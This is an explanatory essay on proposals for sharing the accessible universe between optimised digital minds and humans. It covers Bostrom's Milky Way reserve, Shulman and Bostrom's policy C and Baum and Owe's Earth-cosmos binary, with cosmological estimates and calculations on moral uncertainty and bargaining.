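# Sharing the universe between optimised minds and humans: proposals, objections and the case for deciding later

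## What would be shared out, and why the question arises

If people on Earth ever gain the means to rearrange the stars and galaxies within their reach, somebody will have to decide what to do with them. A small literature in ethics and the study of the far future deals with that decision. One family of proposals would give nearly all of the universe to whatever produces the most moral value and keep a small part for humans and other life from Earth. Other writers reject this split in favour of one side or the other, or would rather postpone the decision.

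Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, pose the problem with a genie that grants one wish. The genie can do anything to the accessible part of the cosmos that the laws of physics allow, as fast and for as long as they allow. It can send spacecraft to distant planets and make them habitable, or take the planets apart and put the pieces in orbit as solar collectors. It cannot do its own moral reasoning, so the wish can be to "maximize expected utility", which names a moral framework, but not to do whatever is right.

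That last restriction does most of the work. Without it, people could hand the question to the genie and go home.

Baum and Owe think it is plausible that advanced AI, perhaps together with nanotechnology, could come close to being such a genie. The argument is mostly about automation. If machines can do any task that people can do, including building factories that build more factories, then the size of a project stops being an obstacle, and a system that ran the whole process would have few limits besides physics and its instructions. The comparison with a genie is weakest on moral reasoning, since nothing obvious prevents a machine that can plan an intergalactic project from thinking about ethics as well, though it's a separate question whether anyone should trust its conclusions.

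Humans are also made of matter that could be turned into something else. Evolution fitted human bodies for reproduction, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were also the best possible arrangement of atoms for producing welfare. A genie told to maximise welfare might therefore replace people with something that would have more of it. Baum and Owe's "Difficult Question" is whether anyone given the chance should replace humanity with something superior in every morally relevant respect, if doing so would end every human life.

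### How much there is

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) uses a figure of about 250 billion stars for the Milky Way. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that the observable universe contains about 400 billion galaxies. *A Map of the Universe*, an astronomical paper, gives a lower figure of about 170 billion because it counts only bright galaxies.

More than 95% of the galaxies that astronomers can observe are already out of reach. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so light leaving Earth today would never reach the most distant galaxies. Ord puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years, measured by where the galaxies are now. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

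Probes are slower than light, so the accessible universe (the part that probes launched from Earth could still reach) is smaller still. A probe that holds a constant fraction of light speed covers that fraction of the distance light would, and the volume within reach grows as the cube of the distance. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could therefore reach an eighth of the volume that light could, and at a tenth of light speed they could reach a thousandth.

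However, expansion gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes, so Ord's travellers must keep thrusting or break the trip into many hops to hold a constant speed. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that their probes coast. The right-hand column below shows Ord's 20 billion galaxies multiplied by the cube of the speed.

| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach of coasting probes (Armstrong and Sandberg) | Galaxies within reach at constant speed (from Ord's total) |
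|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | about 2.5 billion |
| 80% | 762 million | about 10 billion |
| 99% | 4.13 billion | about 19 billion |

At half of light speed, the two columns differ by a factor of about twenty. Most of the gap comes from coasting, which roughly halves the distance and so cuts the volume by a factor of about eight. The rest is mainly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies.

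All of these numbers depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which a constant dark energy drives the expansion. Ord notes that this model could be wrong. If the expansion does not keep accelerating, there may be no finite limit on the galaxies within reach. If dark energy grows stronger, the expansion will eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. The numbers also assume that nobody else has plans for these galaxies. The exact count does not matter much for the argument about sharing, because even on the lowest figure in the table, the Milky Way is less than one hundred-millionth of the galaxies available.

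### How probes could settle it

Armstrong and Sandberg describe sending a very small machine to each galaxy, where it would build what it needs, starting with copies of itself, because sending a fleet of settlers to every galaxy would take far too many resources. They work through the project step by step, starting from today's solar system.

1. *Collect energy.* Robots lay out one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet. They throw the material into space and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun, which beam more power back to the mine. Each batch takes five years to process and place, but every batch speeds up the next ones, and Mercury is gone after 31 years. What remains is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that captures much of the Sun's output.
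2. *Launch.* Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, fling probes at every reachable galaxy at more or less the same time. A far galaxy costs about as much as a near one, apart from the wait. At the lower speeds two probes per galaxy are enough. At 99% of light speed a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram can destroy a probe, so forty set out for each galaxy.
3. *Brake.* Each probe slows itself with rockets. The part that does the copying weighs only 30 grams, but the whole probe weighs 35 tonnes if it arrives at half of light speed on nuclear fission, or 5 kilograms at 99% on antimatter.
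4. *Copy.* The machine lands on a planet or an asteroid, gathers raw material and builds more machines. These put up a new Dyson swarm and launch probes at the other stars of that galaxy. Two or three generations of copies reach nearly every star.

The entire launch would use at most six hours of the Sun's output, which gives the paper its title. Ord estimates that travellers moving at a constant fraction of light speed would reach half of the galaxies accessible to them in 30 billion years and 99% in 100 billion years, when many stars will still be burning.

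Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means checking a design against known physics rather than against what people can currently build. They extrapolate their 30-gram payload from nature, where an acorn of about one gram can grow into an oak, and they concede that their fission rocket is optimistic. They also repeat the calculation with a 500-tonne self-copying machine, based on a detailed design from 1980. The launch would then require between about 750 and 11,400 years of the Sun's output. That is very short compared with the lifetime of a galaxy, so the conclusion would hold even if the payload estimate were far too low. It would fail, however, if machines could not copy themselves and work unattended for aeons.

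The apparent absence of alien probes is evidence against this, and it is why Armstrong and Sandberg did the work. If spreading between galaxies is easy, other civilisations should have done it. Probes sent two billion years ago at half the speed of light from any of some 2.5 million galaxies could have reached us by now. Technological civilisations may be extremely rare, or something nobody on Earth has thought of may stop them from expanding. The paper leaves this open.

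### What an optimised region might be

An optimised region is a part of the universe that someone has rearranged to produce as much as possible of some chosen value. It is usually imagined as a great deal of computing hardware. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) uses an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by a single star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ or fewer, and simulating a convincing environment adds little, so one star could support about 10²⁵ human-like minds at any moment. Bostrom assumes that the same star could support about 10¹⁰ biological humans. Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible will therefore prefer computers to planets, because computers could support about a million billion times as many.

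A mind of this kind is a *digital mind*, meaning one that runs on computer hardware and may have experiences or interests that matter morally. Bostrom assumes that a good enough simulation of a brain would have experiences. If he is wrong, the 10²⁵ minds have no moral value.

The hardware might not be switched on for a long time. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe cools as it expands. Ord calculates that after 500 billion years the same amount of energy could power a trillion times as much computation. He treats this as an upper bound, since it may be impossible to build machines that work in such cold. If even part of this gain is achievable, an ideally managed region could contain stored fuel and no active minds for longer than the present age of the universe.

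The minds need not resemble people either. *Hedonium* is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resource. The definition doesn't require memory, friendship or a personality, so a region full of hedonium might contain nothing a human would recognise as a person. Hedonium is only one candidate, as Baum and Owe leave the choice of value open and would also allow a mixture, such as happiness and biodiversity.

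All this looks attractive under *total utilitarianism*, the moral theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. A total utilitarian counts a galaxy that could hold happy minds but doesn't as a loss equal to the missing happiness. On a person-affecting view, people owe benefits to those who exist or will exist anyway but have no duty to create happy beings, so an empty galaxy wrongs nobody. Bostrom points out that distant galaxies could still matter a great deal on that view if some people now alive survive long enough to use them. He thinks it rash to put the chance of this below about 1%.

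### Why the choice might be final

The genie grants only one wish. Real technology need not be so strict, but it could bring about *lock-in*, a state in which some feature of civilisation can no longer be changed for a very long time. The expansion of the universe makes this more likely. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years it will have cut off each group of galaxies from all the others, and from then on no outsider can correct a settlement that has gone wrong. The accessible universe also shrinks a little every year, so waiting reduces how much can be reached. Ord also worries about the opposite danger, that the settlers' values may drift over billions of years until the original aims fail. The people making the choice might not know whether it will last.

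### Where the idea came from

Baum and Owe trace the idea of dividing space between humans and AIs to science fiction and related writing. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), biological and enhanced humans have the Earth, while disembodied intelligences live in simulated worlds on hardware spread across the solar system. Hans Moravec suggested in *Robot* (1998) that AIs and enhanced humans should pursue their goals away from Earth and leave ordinary humans to theirs. Charles Stross reversed this arrangement in *Accelerando* (2005), where AIs occupy the inner solar system and push humans outwards.

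Academic work began with a more modest proposal. In 2004 and 2006 Cockell and Horneck proposed "planetary parks", regions of a planet such as Mars that settlers would leave in their original condition. In 2005 Hugo de Garis predicted that people would split bitterly over whether to build AI that might replace humanity with something superior in some respects. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered turning almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium while keeping the Milky Way for humans. Baum and Owe wrote the first long analysis of the general scheme in 2022. "Earth-cosmos binary", by Baum alone, appeared in the journal *Futures* in April 2026, and he describes it as a "rough proposal" in the publications list on his website.

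### Five answers

Supporters of a human reserve would give nearly everything to optimised minds and keep a small part, anything from the Earth and its surroundings to the whole Milky Way, for life from Earth. Strict optimisers would allow no reserve, because its matter could produce more value as something else. Preservationists want the cosmos, or most of it, left undisturbed. Another camp doubts that people will ever agree on one value, and would divide the universe by agreement so that each set of values gets its own region. Advocates of long deliberation would postpone the decision and do nothing irreversible with the stars until people have had much more time to think.

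## Almost everything for optimised minds, a small share for humans

Bostrom came to the idea of a human reserve while discussing what goal to give a superintelligent AI. One option in *Superintelligence* is to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and let it work out what that is. A milder option is to tell it to choose, among the actions that morality permits, the one humanity would prefer if people knew more and thought better. How much human preferences would count under this option depends on which moral theory is true. People could have most of what they want if morality is a short list of prohibitions, but their preferences would hardly matter if it permits only the best available action.

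Bostrom illustrates the second possibility with hedonistic consequentialism. On this theory, an action is permissible only if no other feasible action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. An AI that knew the theory was true might turn the whole accessible universe into hedonium, which would probably kill everyone. People would lose more than the rest of an ordinary life, because the same AI could have given them much longer and richer lives.

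He then suggests a compromise. The AI could convert everything except a small preserve, "say the Milky Way", which would go to humans and other animals. A hundred billion galaxies would still produce as much pleasure as possible, and the remaining one could hold civilisations that last for billions of years. (Ord's estimate of the galaxies within reach is lower, at 20 billion or fewer.)

Bostrom says he would be inclined to prefer this compromise, and that someone can prefer it while still giving morality great weight, but he doesn't claim that morality allows it. If hedonistic consequentialism is true, keeping the Milky Way for humans is wrong, because the AI could create more pleasure by using it. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, rejects even the preference, arguing that the choice affects only the Milky Way and that hedonium elsewhere can't excuse the loss there.

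Bostrom's other argument is easier to defend. If the morally best proposal requires so much that nobody will carry it out, then a nearly ideal proposal with a real chance may be better to promote, even from a purely moral point of view. Its supporters needn't deceive anyone, since they can say openly that the ideal would be better. The compromise also gives up very little. A hedonistic consequentialist should give up one galaxy in a hundred billion if doing so raises the chance of getting the others by more than one part in a hundred billion.

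### Nine ways to get more from the same resources

The Milky Way passage relies on the theory that only pleasure and suffering matter, which many philosophers reject. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, reach a similar compromise without it. They discuss *super-beneficiaries*, beings far more efficient than humans at turning resources into well-being. Robert Nozick imagined such a being in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. His "utility monster" gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism would require everyone to sacrifice everything to it. Shulman and Bostrom think that software could make these beings real, and that they would then cause trouble for most other moral theories too. For example, if governments should direct aid to those who benefit most from it, digital minds would have a strong claim.

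Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could benefit more than humans. Three of these concern numbers and resources, and they apply on almost any theory of well-being. The first is *reproductive capacity*. Because software is easy to copy, a population of digital minds could grow as fast as people built hardware for it. The second is *cost of living*. They imagine an energy budget that could support either one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year, which would be 120 times as much life for the same energy. The third is *subjective speed*. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Even someone with a person-affecting view has to count this last gain, because a digital mind that already exists could receive it by being sped up.

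Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2020), points out that the first of these is not about efficiency. If digital minds outnumber humans, they may produce more well-being in total, but it doesn't follow that they produce more per unit of resources. Mathers also finds little evidence in the original paper that digital minds would have a low cost of living, apart from the falling price of hardware. Bostrom's older figures, 10²⁵ simulated minds per star against 10¹⁰ biological humans, leave an enormous margin for error.

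Two more ways concern pleasure. Under *hedonic skew*, a digital mind would spend more of its time happy. Hunger limits how much people enjoy food, and boredom and tolerance wear down most other pleasures, but an engineer could leave those limits out. Humans could change too, but they might need brain surgery or a great deal of medication, and a large enough change might mean the original person no longer existed. Mathers suspects that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever. A hedonist could accept that, but someone who thinks a good life needs a balance of different goods could not.

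Under *hedonic range*, the pleasures would be more intense than any human can feel. The argument for this comes from evolution. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no meal or mating adds nearly as many per second, so natural selection would have favoured making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. A designed mind could have pleasures as strong as the worst torments. Mathers doubts that the maximum intensity can differ between minds, since it is hard to say what would make one being's pleasure more intense than another's. A commenter replied that someone could start with a digital copy of a human brain and alter it step by step, making its experiences stronger each time. That seems a reasonable way to make the comparison meaningful, though the commenter wasn't sure it would give an exact number.

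The sixth and seventh ways apply if well-being consists in getting what one wants. *Inexpensive preferences* are the simplest case on the list. An engineer could build a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist, and its preference would already be satisfied. Some philosophers refuse to count preferences this silly, but a digital mind could also want love, knowledge and achievement and get them in virtual reality using few resources. *Preference strength* is much harder to establish. The usual mathematics of preference measures how strongly an agent wants one thing compared with other things it wants, but provides no common unit for comparing different agents. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge this, and Mathers finds no real argument in their paper that digital minds would want things more strongly than people do.

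The eighth covers *objective list goods and flourishing*, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and virtue, which some philosophers think are good for a person however that person feels about them. A digital mind could know more than any human, keep up more friendships for longer, and start life with a complete moral education and no temptation to ignore it. The ninth is *mind scale*. If a mind's well-being grows more slowly with size than the resources it needs, the best use of resources is a vast number of tiny minds. If it grows faster, a few giant minds are best. Human-sized minds are best only if something special happens at roughly that size, which would be a suspicious coincidence. Even then, a lot of the human brain would be unnecessary. Much of the cortex processes detailed vision, for instance, and blind people are no less conscious than anyone else.

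Shulman and Bostrom think their conclusion is robust because any one of the nine ways would be enough. But most of the nine would fail if software cannot have experiences, and the paper assumes that a suitable AI could be conscious. The one most likely to still work relies on preferences that take few resources to satisfy, since a preference can be defined by its effect on behaviour. So having nine ways makes the conclusion much more robust to mistakes about what well-being is than to mistakes about which things have it.

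### Three policies

The paper then compares three ways to divide resources. Policy A gives everything to humans, and policy B gives everything to super-beneficiaries. Policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that C is about 99.99% as good as B for a total utilitarian, and that it may be at least 90% as good as A "from an ordinary human perspective".

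A share of 0.01% for humans is far more generous than Bostrom's earlier proposal. If it applied to Ord's 20 billion galaxies, humans would get two million of them.

If every extra unit of resources produces the same amount of extra well-being, then 99.99% of the resources produce 99.99% of the well-being. The loss is still huge in absolute terms. If 10²² stars are within reach, humans get 10¹⁸ of them, which on Bostrom's figures could run 10⁴³ humanlike minds at once. A total utilitarian with a free choice between B and C should therefore choose B.

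But nobody is likely to have a free choice. Suppose that without an agreement the two sides would compete, the winner would take everything, and losing would be worth nothing to either side. A total utilitarian does better by agreeing to C unless their chance of winning is above 99.99%. Humans who would keep 90% of what they care about under C do better by agreeing unless their own chance is above 90%. Both sides should therefore accept C if the utilitarian's chance of winning is between 10% and 99.99%. This is one way to explain the paper's claim that agreeing on C in advance is attractive, whether to guard against moral error, to respect other people's values or as practical politics.

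The paper also recommends that any such agreement guard against superhuman misery, since the engineering that could produce superhuman happiness could presumably produce that too. Preventing it should have broad support, even if it requires some sacrifice from humans. Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is keeping the agreement once digital minds outnumber people, and they suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold it.

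Policy A has few defenders in this literature. Nicholas Agar argued in 2010 that humans have reason to oppose the creation of beings with greater moral claims than their own, because humans would then owe them so much. Bostrom has moved further from that position over time. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), a draft about norms that might already exist among advanced civilisations or other powerful beings, he writes that focusing only on the welfare of humans and other life from Earth "may be objectionable and unwise".

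### What a small share is worth to humans

The 90% figure is much less well supported. Shulman and Bostrom's only argument for it is that digital minds would make the world astronomically richer. As Mathers observes, this doesn't show that a tiny share of the wealth would be nearly as good for humans as all of it. Shulman and Bostrom presumably mean that extra resources benefit people less as they get richer, but they don't say this or explain how quickly the benefit falls.

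An illustrative calculation can show how quickly it would have to fall. Suppose that value to humans grows with the logarithm of their resources, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Let the total be 10⁴⁰ times some baseline, such as what humanity uses now, and give the baseline a value of zero. Owning everything is then worth 40 steps, and a share *s* of the total keeps this fraction of the value:

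value kept = 1 + log₁₀(*s*) / 40

A share of 0.01%, or 10⁻⁴, loses four of the 40 steps and so keeps 90% of the value. The table compares this result with those under two other assumptions about how value grows.

| Human share | Kept if value is logarithmic | Kept if value grows with the square root | Kept if value is linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of everything | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| One galaxy in 10¹¹ | 72.5% | 0.0003% | one part in 10¹¹ |
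| One star in 10²² | 45% | one part in 10¹¹ | one part in 10²² |

The figure of 10⁴⁰ was chosen for simplicity, but changing it makes little difference. Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives, according to *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on his book. That is 10⁴⁸ times the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now, and with that factor a 0.01% share would keep about 92% of the value. With a factor of only 10³⁰, it would keep 87%.

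The shape of the curve matters far more. If value grows as the square root of resources, returns diminish quite strongly, since doubling the value takes four times the resources. Yet policy C would then give humans only 1% of the value they could have had. Shulman and Bostrom's argument therefore works only if returns diminish about as fast as a logarithm's, or faster. If there is a limit to how good human lives can get, and one galaxy is enough to reach it, humans lose nothing.

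Which curve is right depends partly on who counts as human. For a fixed number of people with ordinary human lives, the logarithm seems plausible, and may be too pessimistic about small shares. If human descendants multiply until they fill whatever space they have, and every good life counts, then value is close to linear and the reserve secures very little of what is possible. Mathers notes that Bostrom also suggested in *Astronomical Waste*, only as a possibility, that an advanced civilisation might find new, resource-intensive ways to make a single life go extremely well. Mathers doesn't regard this as a contradiction.

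The paper's own list of nine advantages of digital minds raises a further difficulty, because a person who became software could gain some of them. Shulman and Bostrom say that at low speeds, a digital mind's gains from running faster are close to linear in the hardware it pays for. Uploaded people might therefore have much more use for a second galaxy than biological humans would. The 90% claim is most convincing for people who want to stay roughly as they are.

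### A hedge against being wrong about morality

Someone deciding alone, with nobody to bargain with, might also choose policy C because of *moral uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which moral view is correct. Shulman and Bostrom describe someone who thinks it would probably be best to give everything to super-beneficiaries but isn't sure. They find it more plausible for such a person to set aside at least some resources for existing humans than to give super-beneficiaries everything.

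The main alternative in their discussion is a person-affecting view. They think most people would reject a strict version, since it would give the present generation no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people who don't exist yet. Mathers replies that someone can regard the creation of happy people as neutral without accepting everything in the strict version. In any case, a view that gives some extra weight to people who already exist is enough to support the hedge.

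Once super-beneficiaries exist, a person-affecting view no longer favours humans over them, because they are existing beings too. This reason for reserving a share for humans therefore applies only to decisions made before then.

Deciding how large the reserve should be requires a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) describe the most widely supported rule, which works like the ordinary rule for uncertain facts. A person scores every option by each moral theory, multiplies each score by their credence in that theory (how likely they think it is to be true), adds the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total.

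The scores have to be on a common scale, and here the trouble with preference strength returns, because nobody has a generally accepted way to compare the stakes of one moral theory with those of another. One solution is to score the best option under each theory as 1 and the worst as 0. Let *p* be the credence in total utilitarianism, with the rest going to a human-centred view that values resources logarithmically, as in the example above. If humans receive a share *s*, the expected value is

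*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 + ln *s* / 92)

where 92 is 40 times the natural logarithm of 10. A small increase in the human share costs *p* per unit on the first view and gains (1 − *p*)/(92*s*) on the second. These are equal when

*s* = (1 − *p*) / (92*p*)

For someone who is 99% confident in total utilitarianism, the best human share is about 0.01%, which is policy C. At 50% confidence it is 1.1%, or more than 200 million of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. Bostrom's reserve of one galaxy in 10¹¹ would be best only for someone who thought the chance that total utilitarianism was wrong was about one in a billion. By this calculation, a person with ordinary doubts should keep much more than the Milky Way for humans.

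This result depends heavily on scoring the options from 0 to 1 under each theory, which assumes that the two theories have equally much at stake. A total utilitarian could object that 10⁵⁸ lives are worth more than the comfort of the people now alive. Multiplying the utilitarian scores by a billion shrinks the reserve by a factor of a billion. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that, when theories share a common scale, the expected-value rule generally favours the total view and its close relatives more and more as the number of lives at stake grows, even for someone who thinks those theories are unlikely to be true.

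Suppose that one good life counts equally on both views, and that the human-centred view could gain at most the equivalent of one extra life for each person alive today. The stakes then differ by a factor of about 10⁴⁸. If credence is split evenly between the two views, the formula gives humans less than they have now.

Newberry and Ord call this kind of problem fanaticism. A theory can dominate a decision because it implies enormous stakes, even though the person deciding hardly believes it. The 0 to 1 scale prevents that, but oddly, it depends on which options are listed. If someone adds the option of filling the universe with suffering as intense as the pleasure would have been, the utilitarian scale has to stretch to include it. The difference between policies A and B then takes up only half of that scale, and if the human-centred scale stays the same, the best human share doubles. It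 is hard to see why adding an option that nobody would choose should give humans 200 million more galaxies.

The hedge also fails if human value rises linearly with the share of resources humans receive, *s*. Expected value is then *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is the credence in total utilitarianism. This is a straight line in *s*, so humans should get nothing if *p* is above 50% and everything if it is below. The expected-value case for a reserve therefore depends on the value of extra resources falling as steeply as the 90% claim requires, and on a scale that keeps the utilitarian stakes from outweighing everything else.

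### Letting moral theories bargain

Newberry and Ord prefer a different rule, which Bostrom first suggested in 2006 and developed with Ord. A person who is uncertain about morality imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and suggest compromises before voting. Newberry and Ord favour "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 1% of the votes has a 1% chance of winning.

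This gives even a small minority something to bargain with. Suppose that 99 delegates are total utilitarians and one is human-centred. If they all vote for their favourite policies, there is a 1% chance that humans get the whole universe. The utilitarians would give up nearly 1% of the universe to remove that risk. The human-centred delegate would accept far less than that if they value resources logarithmically, so Policy C would suit both sides.

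In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves works out a precise version using the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula from economics. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) return to the subject in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Greaves assumes that if the delegates fail to agree, a lottery decides, and each theory's favourite option wins with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. For each option, the formula takes each theory's gain over this lottery, raises it to the power of the credence in that theory, and multiplies the results. The formula selects the option with the largest product. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by a billion increases every product by the same factor, so the choice stays the same. This removes the problem of scale that undermined the previous calculation.

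The table below applies both rules to the same illustrative example, counting a human share of zero as worth zero to the human-centred view.

| Credence in total utilitarianism | Expected value, logarithmic | Bargaining, logarithmic | Expected value, linear | Bargaining, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% | 1.2% | any share | 50% |
| 90% | 0.12% | 0.015% | 0 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.011% | 0.00013% | 0 | 1% |

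In the linear case, bargaining gives humans a share equal to the credence in the human-centred view, whereas the expected-value rule usually gives them nothing. But with logarithmic value and 99% credence in total utilitarianism, bargaining gives humans about one eightieth of what the expected-value rule gives them. This is because the human-centred delegates start with only a 1% chance of winning, so even a tiny guaranteed share is a great improvement for them, and the utilitarians don't have to offer much. Humans would still keep about 85% of the value they could have had.

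Greaves herself is lukewarm about bargaining between moral theories. People also like to spread their bets when they are unsure about ordinary facts, and bargaining neither explains nor supports this. With linear value and even credence, her formula also gives the same score to sharing the universe equally as to tossing a coin to decide whether humans get all of it or none. Most people who want a human reserve want it because they would hate to toss that coin. The rule also gives almost no guidance to someone with any credence in a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. On balance she thinks expected value does slightly better, because it can recommend a split when returns diminish.

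Everything so far assumes that people on each side care only about the size of their own share. The commenter skeptical_lurker questioned this in the discussion under *Superintelligence 24* (Grace, 2015), a later part of the same reading group. They liked the idea of dividing the galaxies, because there are so many that it makes no sense to stake them all on one answer that might be wrong. But some values may be unable to coexist even in separate galaxies. If people in one region prized noble struggle and suffered for it, someone who cared only about reducing suffering would object, however far away that region was. Similarly, someone who thinks it would be horrific to fill the universe with hedonium would not be reassured if humans kept the Milky Way.

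## Preserve Earth and optimise the rest

Shulman and Bostrom would set aside part of the universe mainly because humans would benefit from having it. Baum and Owe add that Earth and the life on it may be worth keeping roughly as they are, even if something better could replace them. They propose an Earth-cosmos binary, which would preserve Earth and some of the space around it for humans and other life from Earth, and optimise the rest of the accessible universe.

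Baum and Owe circulated the 2022 preprint through the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which Baum co-founded and directs. In the preprint, they propose to "preserve" Earth and "radically optimize" everything else. On his website, Baum (2026) summarises the published version in milder language, as conserving Earth "in roughly its current condition" and altering the rest "in some morally desirable way". That would allow improvements well short of the maximum, although a one-sentence summary on a website is weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

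### The Difficult Question

The argument begins with the Difficult Question of whether to replace humanity with something superior in every morally relevant respect, if doing so would end every human life. Nobody can object that the replacements would lack love or consciousness, because if those things matter, the replacements are by definition better in those respects too. The remaining question is whether a better result is enough to justify destroying what already exists.

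One intuition in favour is that if people can make something better, they should. Another is that belonging to a particular species gives a being no extra moral value. Baum and Owe find the arguments against *speciesism*, which means favouring a species merely for being that species, "absolutely compelling". Some writers have drawn radical conclusions from these ideas. Derek Shiller defended the artificial replacement of humanity in 2017, and in 2010 Baum argued that it might be best for human civilisation to sacrifice itself for an extraterrestrial one, or the other way round.

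The opposing intuition is that humanity is good despite its flaws, and that its extinction would be an immense loss. It also seems unfair to ask people to bring about their own deaths and those of everyone they love. Many moral theories don't require anyone to produce the best possible outcome. Even some consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, ask only that people do good. Many people also think there is value in preserving things in more or less their present form, as conservationists do with forests and rivers. Preserving humanity in this sense would still let it change within some range, as long as it did not die out.

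The same question arises for all life on Earth. Someone who cares mainly about whales or rainforests, rather than humans, would still be troubled by an offer to replace every living thing with something better.

If people gradually merged with their machines, or moved their minds into computers, it would be hard to say whether humanity had been preserved or replaced. Baum and Owe set these cases aside because they think a clear replacement is arguably more likely. Excluding them makes the question easier to state, but it also leaves out the people with the best chance of both a much better existence and some continuity with the old one.

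### Preservation without human welfare

Preserving Earth and looking after the people on it are separate goals. Suppose the cosmic genie offered to move every person and animal into a simulation, where they would live longer and happier lives, and then take the planet apart to build computers. If the simulated lives were as good as promised, nobody's welfare would fall. Anyone who still objects must value something about Earth other than the welfare of its inhabitants.

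That something could be the natural processes that made the planet what it is. The philosopher Holmes Rolston has argued that Earth's evolutionary history is worth continuing, and that this gives people a reason to protect the species alive today. Gleiser (2025), in *The Dawn of a Mindful Universe*, wants a global ethic centred on life, in which people see themselves as cohabitants of a diverse and fragile biosphere. In 2021 L. A. Holt considered a humanity advanced enough to settle in space, cut every tie with Earth and live without the biosphere. Holt thought people should still keep the biosphere and their ties to it, partly for their own good and partly because the biosphere has great moral value of its own.

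People who agree on preservation may therefore want different reserves. If the worry is about killing those now alive, a reserve that lasts for the rest of their lives might be enough. Someone who wants humanity to continue needs one that lasts far longer. Someone who values evolution needs ecosystems large enough to keep evolving with little interference, and might not mind if humans eventually disappeared from them.

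### Three choices the proposal leaves open

Baum and Owe describe a way to divide the universe that depends on three choices: where the preserved area ends, what to optimise outside it, and what happens inside it. They comment on each choice but don't settle any.

The boundary's position matters a great deal to the life inside it, though little to the optimisers. Baum and Owe think the reserve could cover the Solar System or even the Milky Way and still leave almost everything for optimisation, but they give no rule for choosing between the two.

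The Sun is growing brighter and will eventually make Earth uninhabitable. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, expects Earth's current habitability to end in one billion years if nobody intervenes. The American Geophysical Union's news item *How long life on Earth could last* (2026) covers a study that may put the limit hundreds of millions of years later than earlier estimates. Earth would still be lifeless long before the optimisers had reached half of their galaxies, which would take 30 billion years on Ord's estimate.

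Harry describes engineering projects to protect Earth from seven long-term threats, including the brightening Sun, the loss of water and the end of plate tectonics. These projects would presumably need energy and material from elsewhere in the Solar System, so a lasting reserve has to include more than the planet. They also stretch the meaning of preservation, because engineers would have to interfere with the planet on an enormous scale to keep its surface roughly as it is.

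Dividing the universe into a preserved Earth and an optimised remainder leaves open what to optimise beyond Earth, and that choice affects almost all of the matter in the plan.

Inside the boundary, Baum and Owe expect life to continue more or less in its present form, perhaps with substantial but not radical improvements. It isn't clear how far those improvements should go. Life in its present form includes disease and a vast number of wild animals that starve or are eaten. The genie could easily stop this suffering, but ending all of it would transform the biosphere.

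### The arguments for dividing it this way

The main argument is that the binary is a good moral compromise, because neither side gives up much. The preservers lose the rest of the universe, but life from Earth has hardly used it. Only five probes are on paths out of the Solar System: two Voyagers, two Pioneers and New Horizons. Otherwise, people mainly look at the stars. Baum and Owe accept that the binary could restrict future space missions and astronomy. If the reserve were only the Solar System, the nearby stars would presumably disappear from the night sky as the optimisers enclosed them.

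This underestimates what people would give up by preserving only Earth. Life has done little beyond Earth so far, but that is a poor measure of what it could do there later. Six hundred million years ago, life had done very little on dry land, and it has since spread across most of it.

A bolder argument is that preserving Earth and optimising everything else might be the best possible arrangement rather than a compromise. Suppose preserving a place and optimising it each have some finite value. Nobody can do both to the same place, so people should do whichever is worth more there. If preservation is worth more on Earth, because of its biosphere, and optimisation is worth more everywhere else, then this arrangement produces the most value in every place.

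Bostrom estimates that a star could support 10²⁵ minds. If the reserve uses all of the Sun's energy, preserving Earth must be worth more than having 10²⁵ happy minds alive at any moment, which is more than a million billion for each person on Earth today. But Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If the optimisers could leave Earth that light and use the rest, preserving Earth would have to outweigh only about half a million minds per person. The optimality argument is therefore much stronger for a small reserve than for a large one, but a reserve meant to last has to be fairly large.

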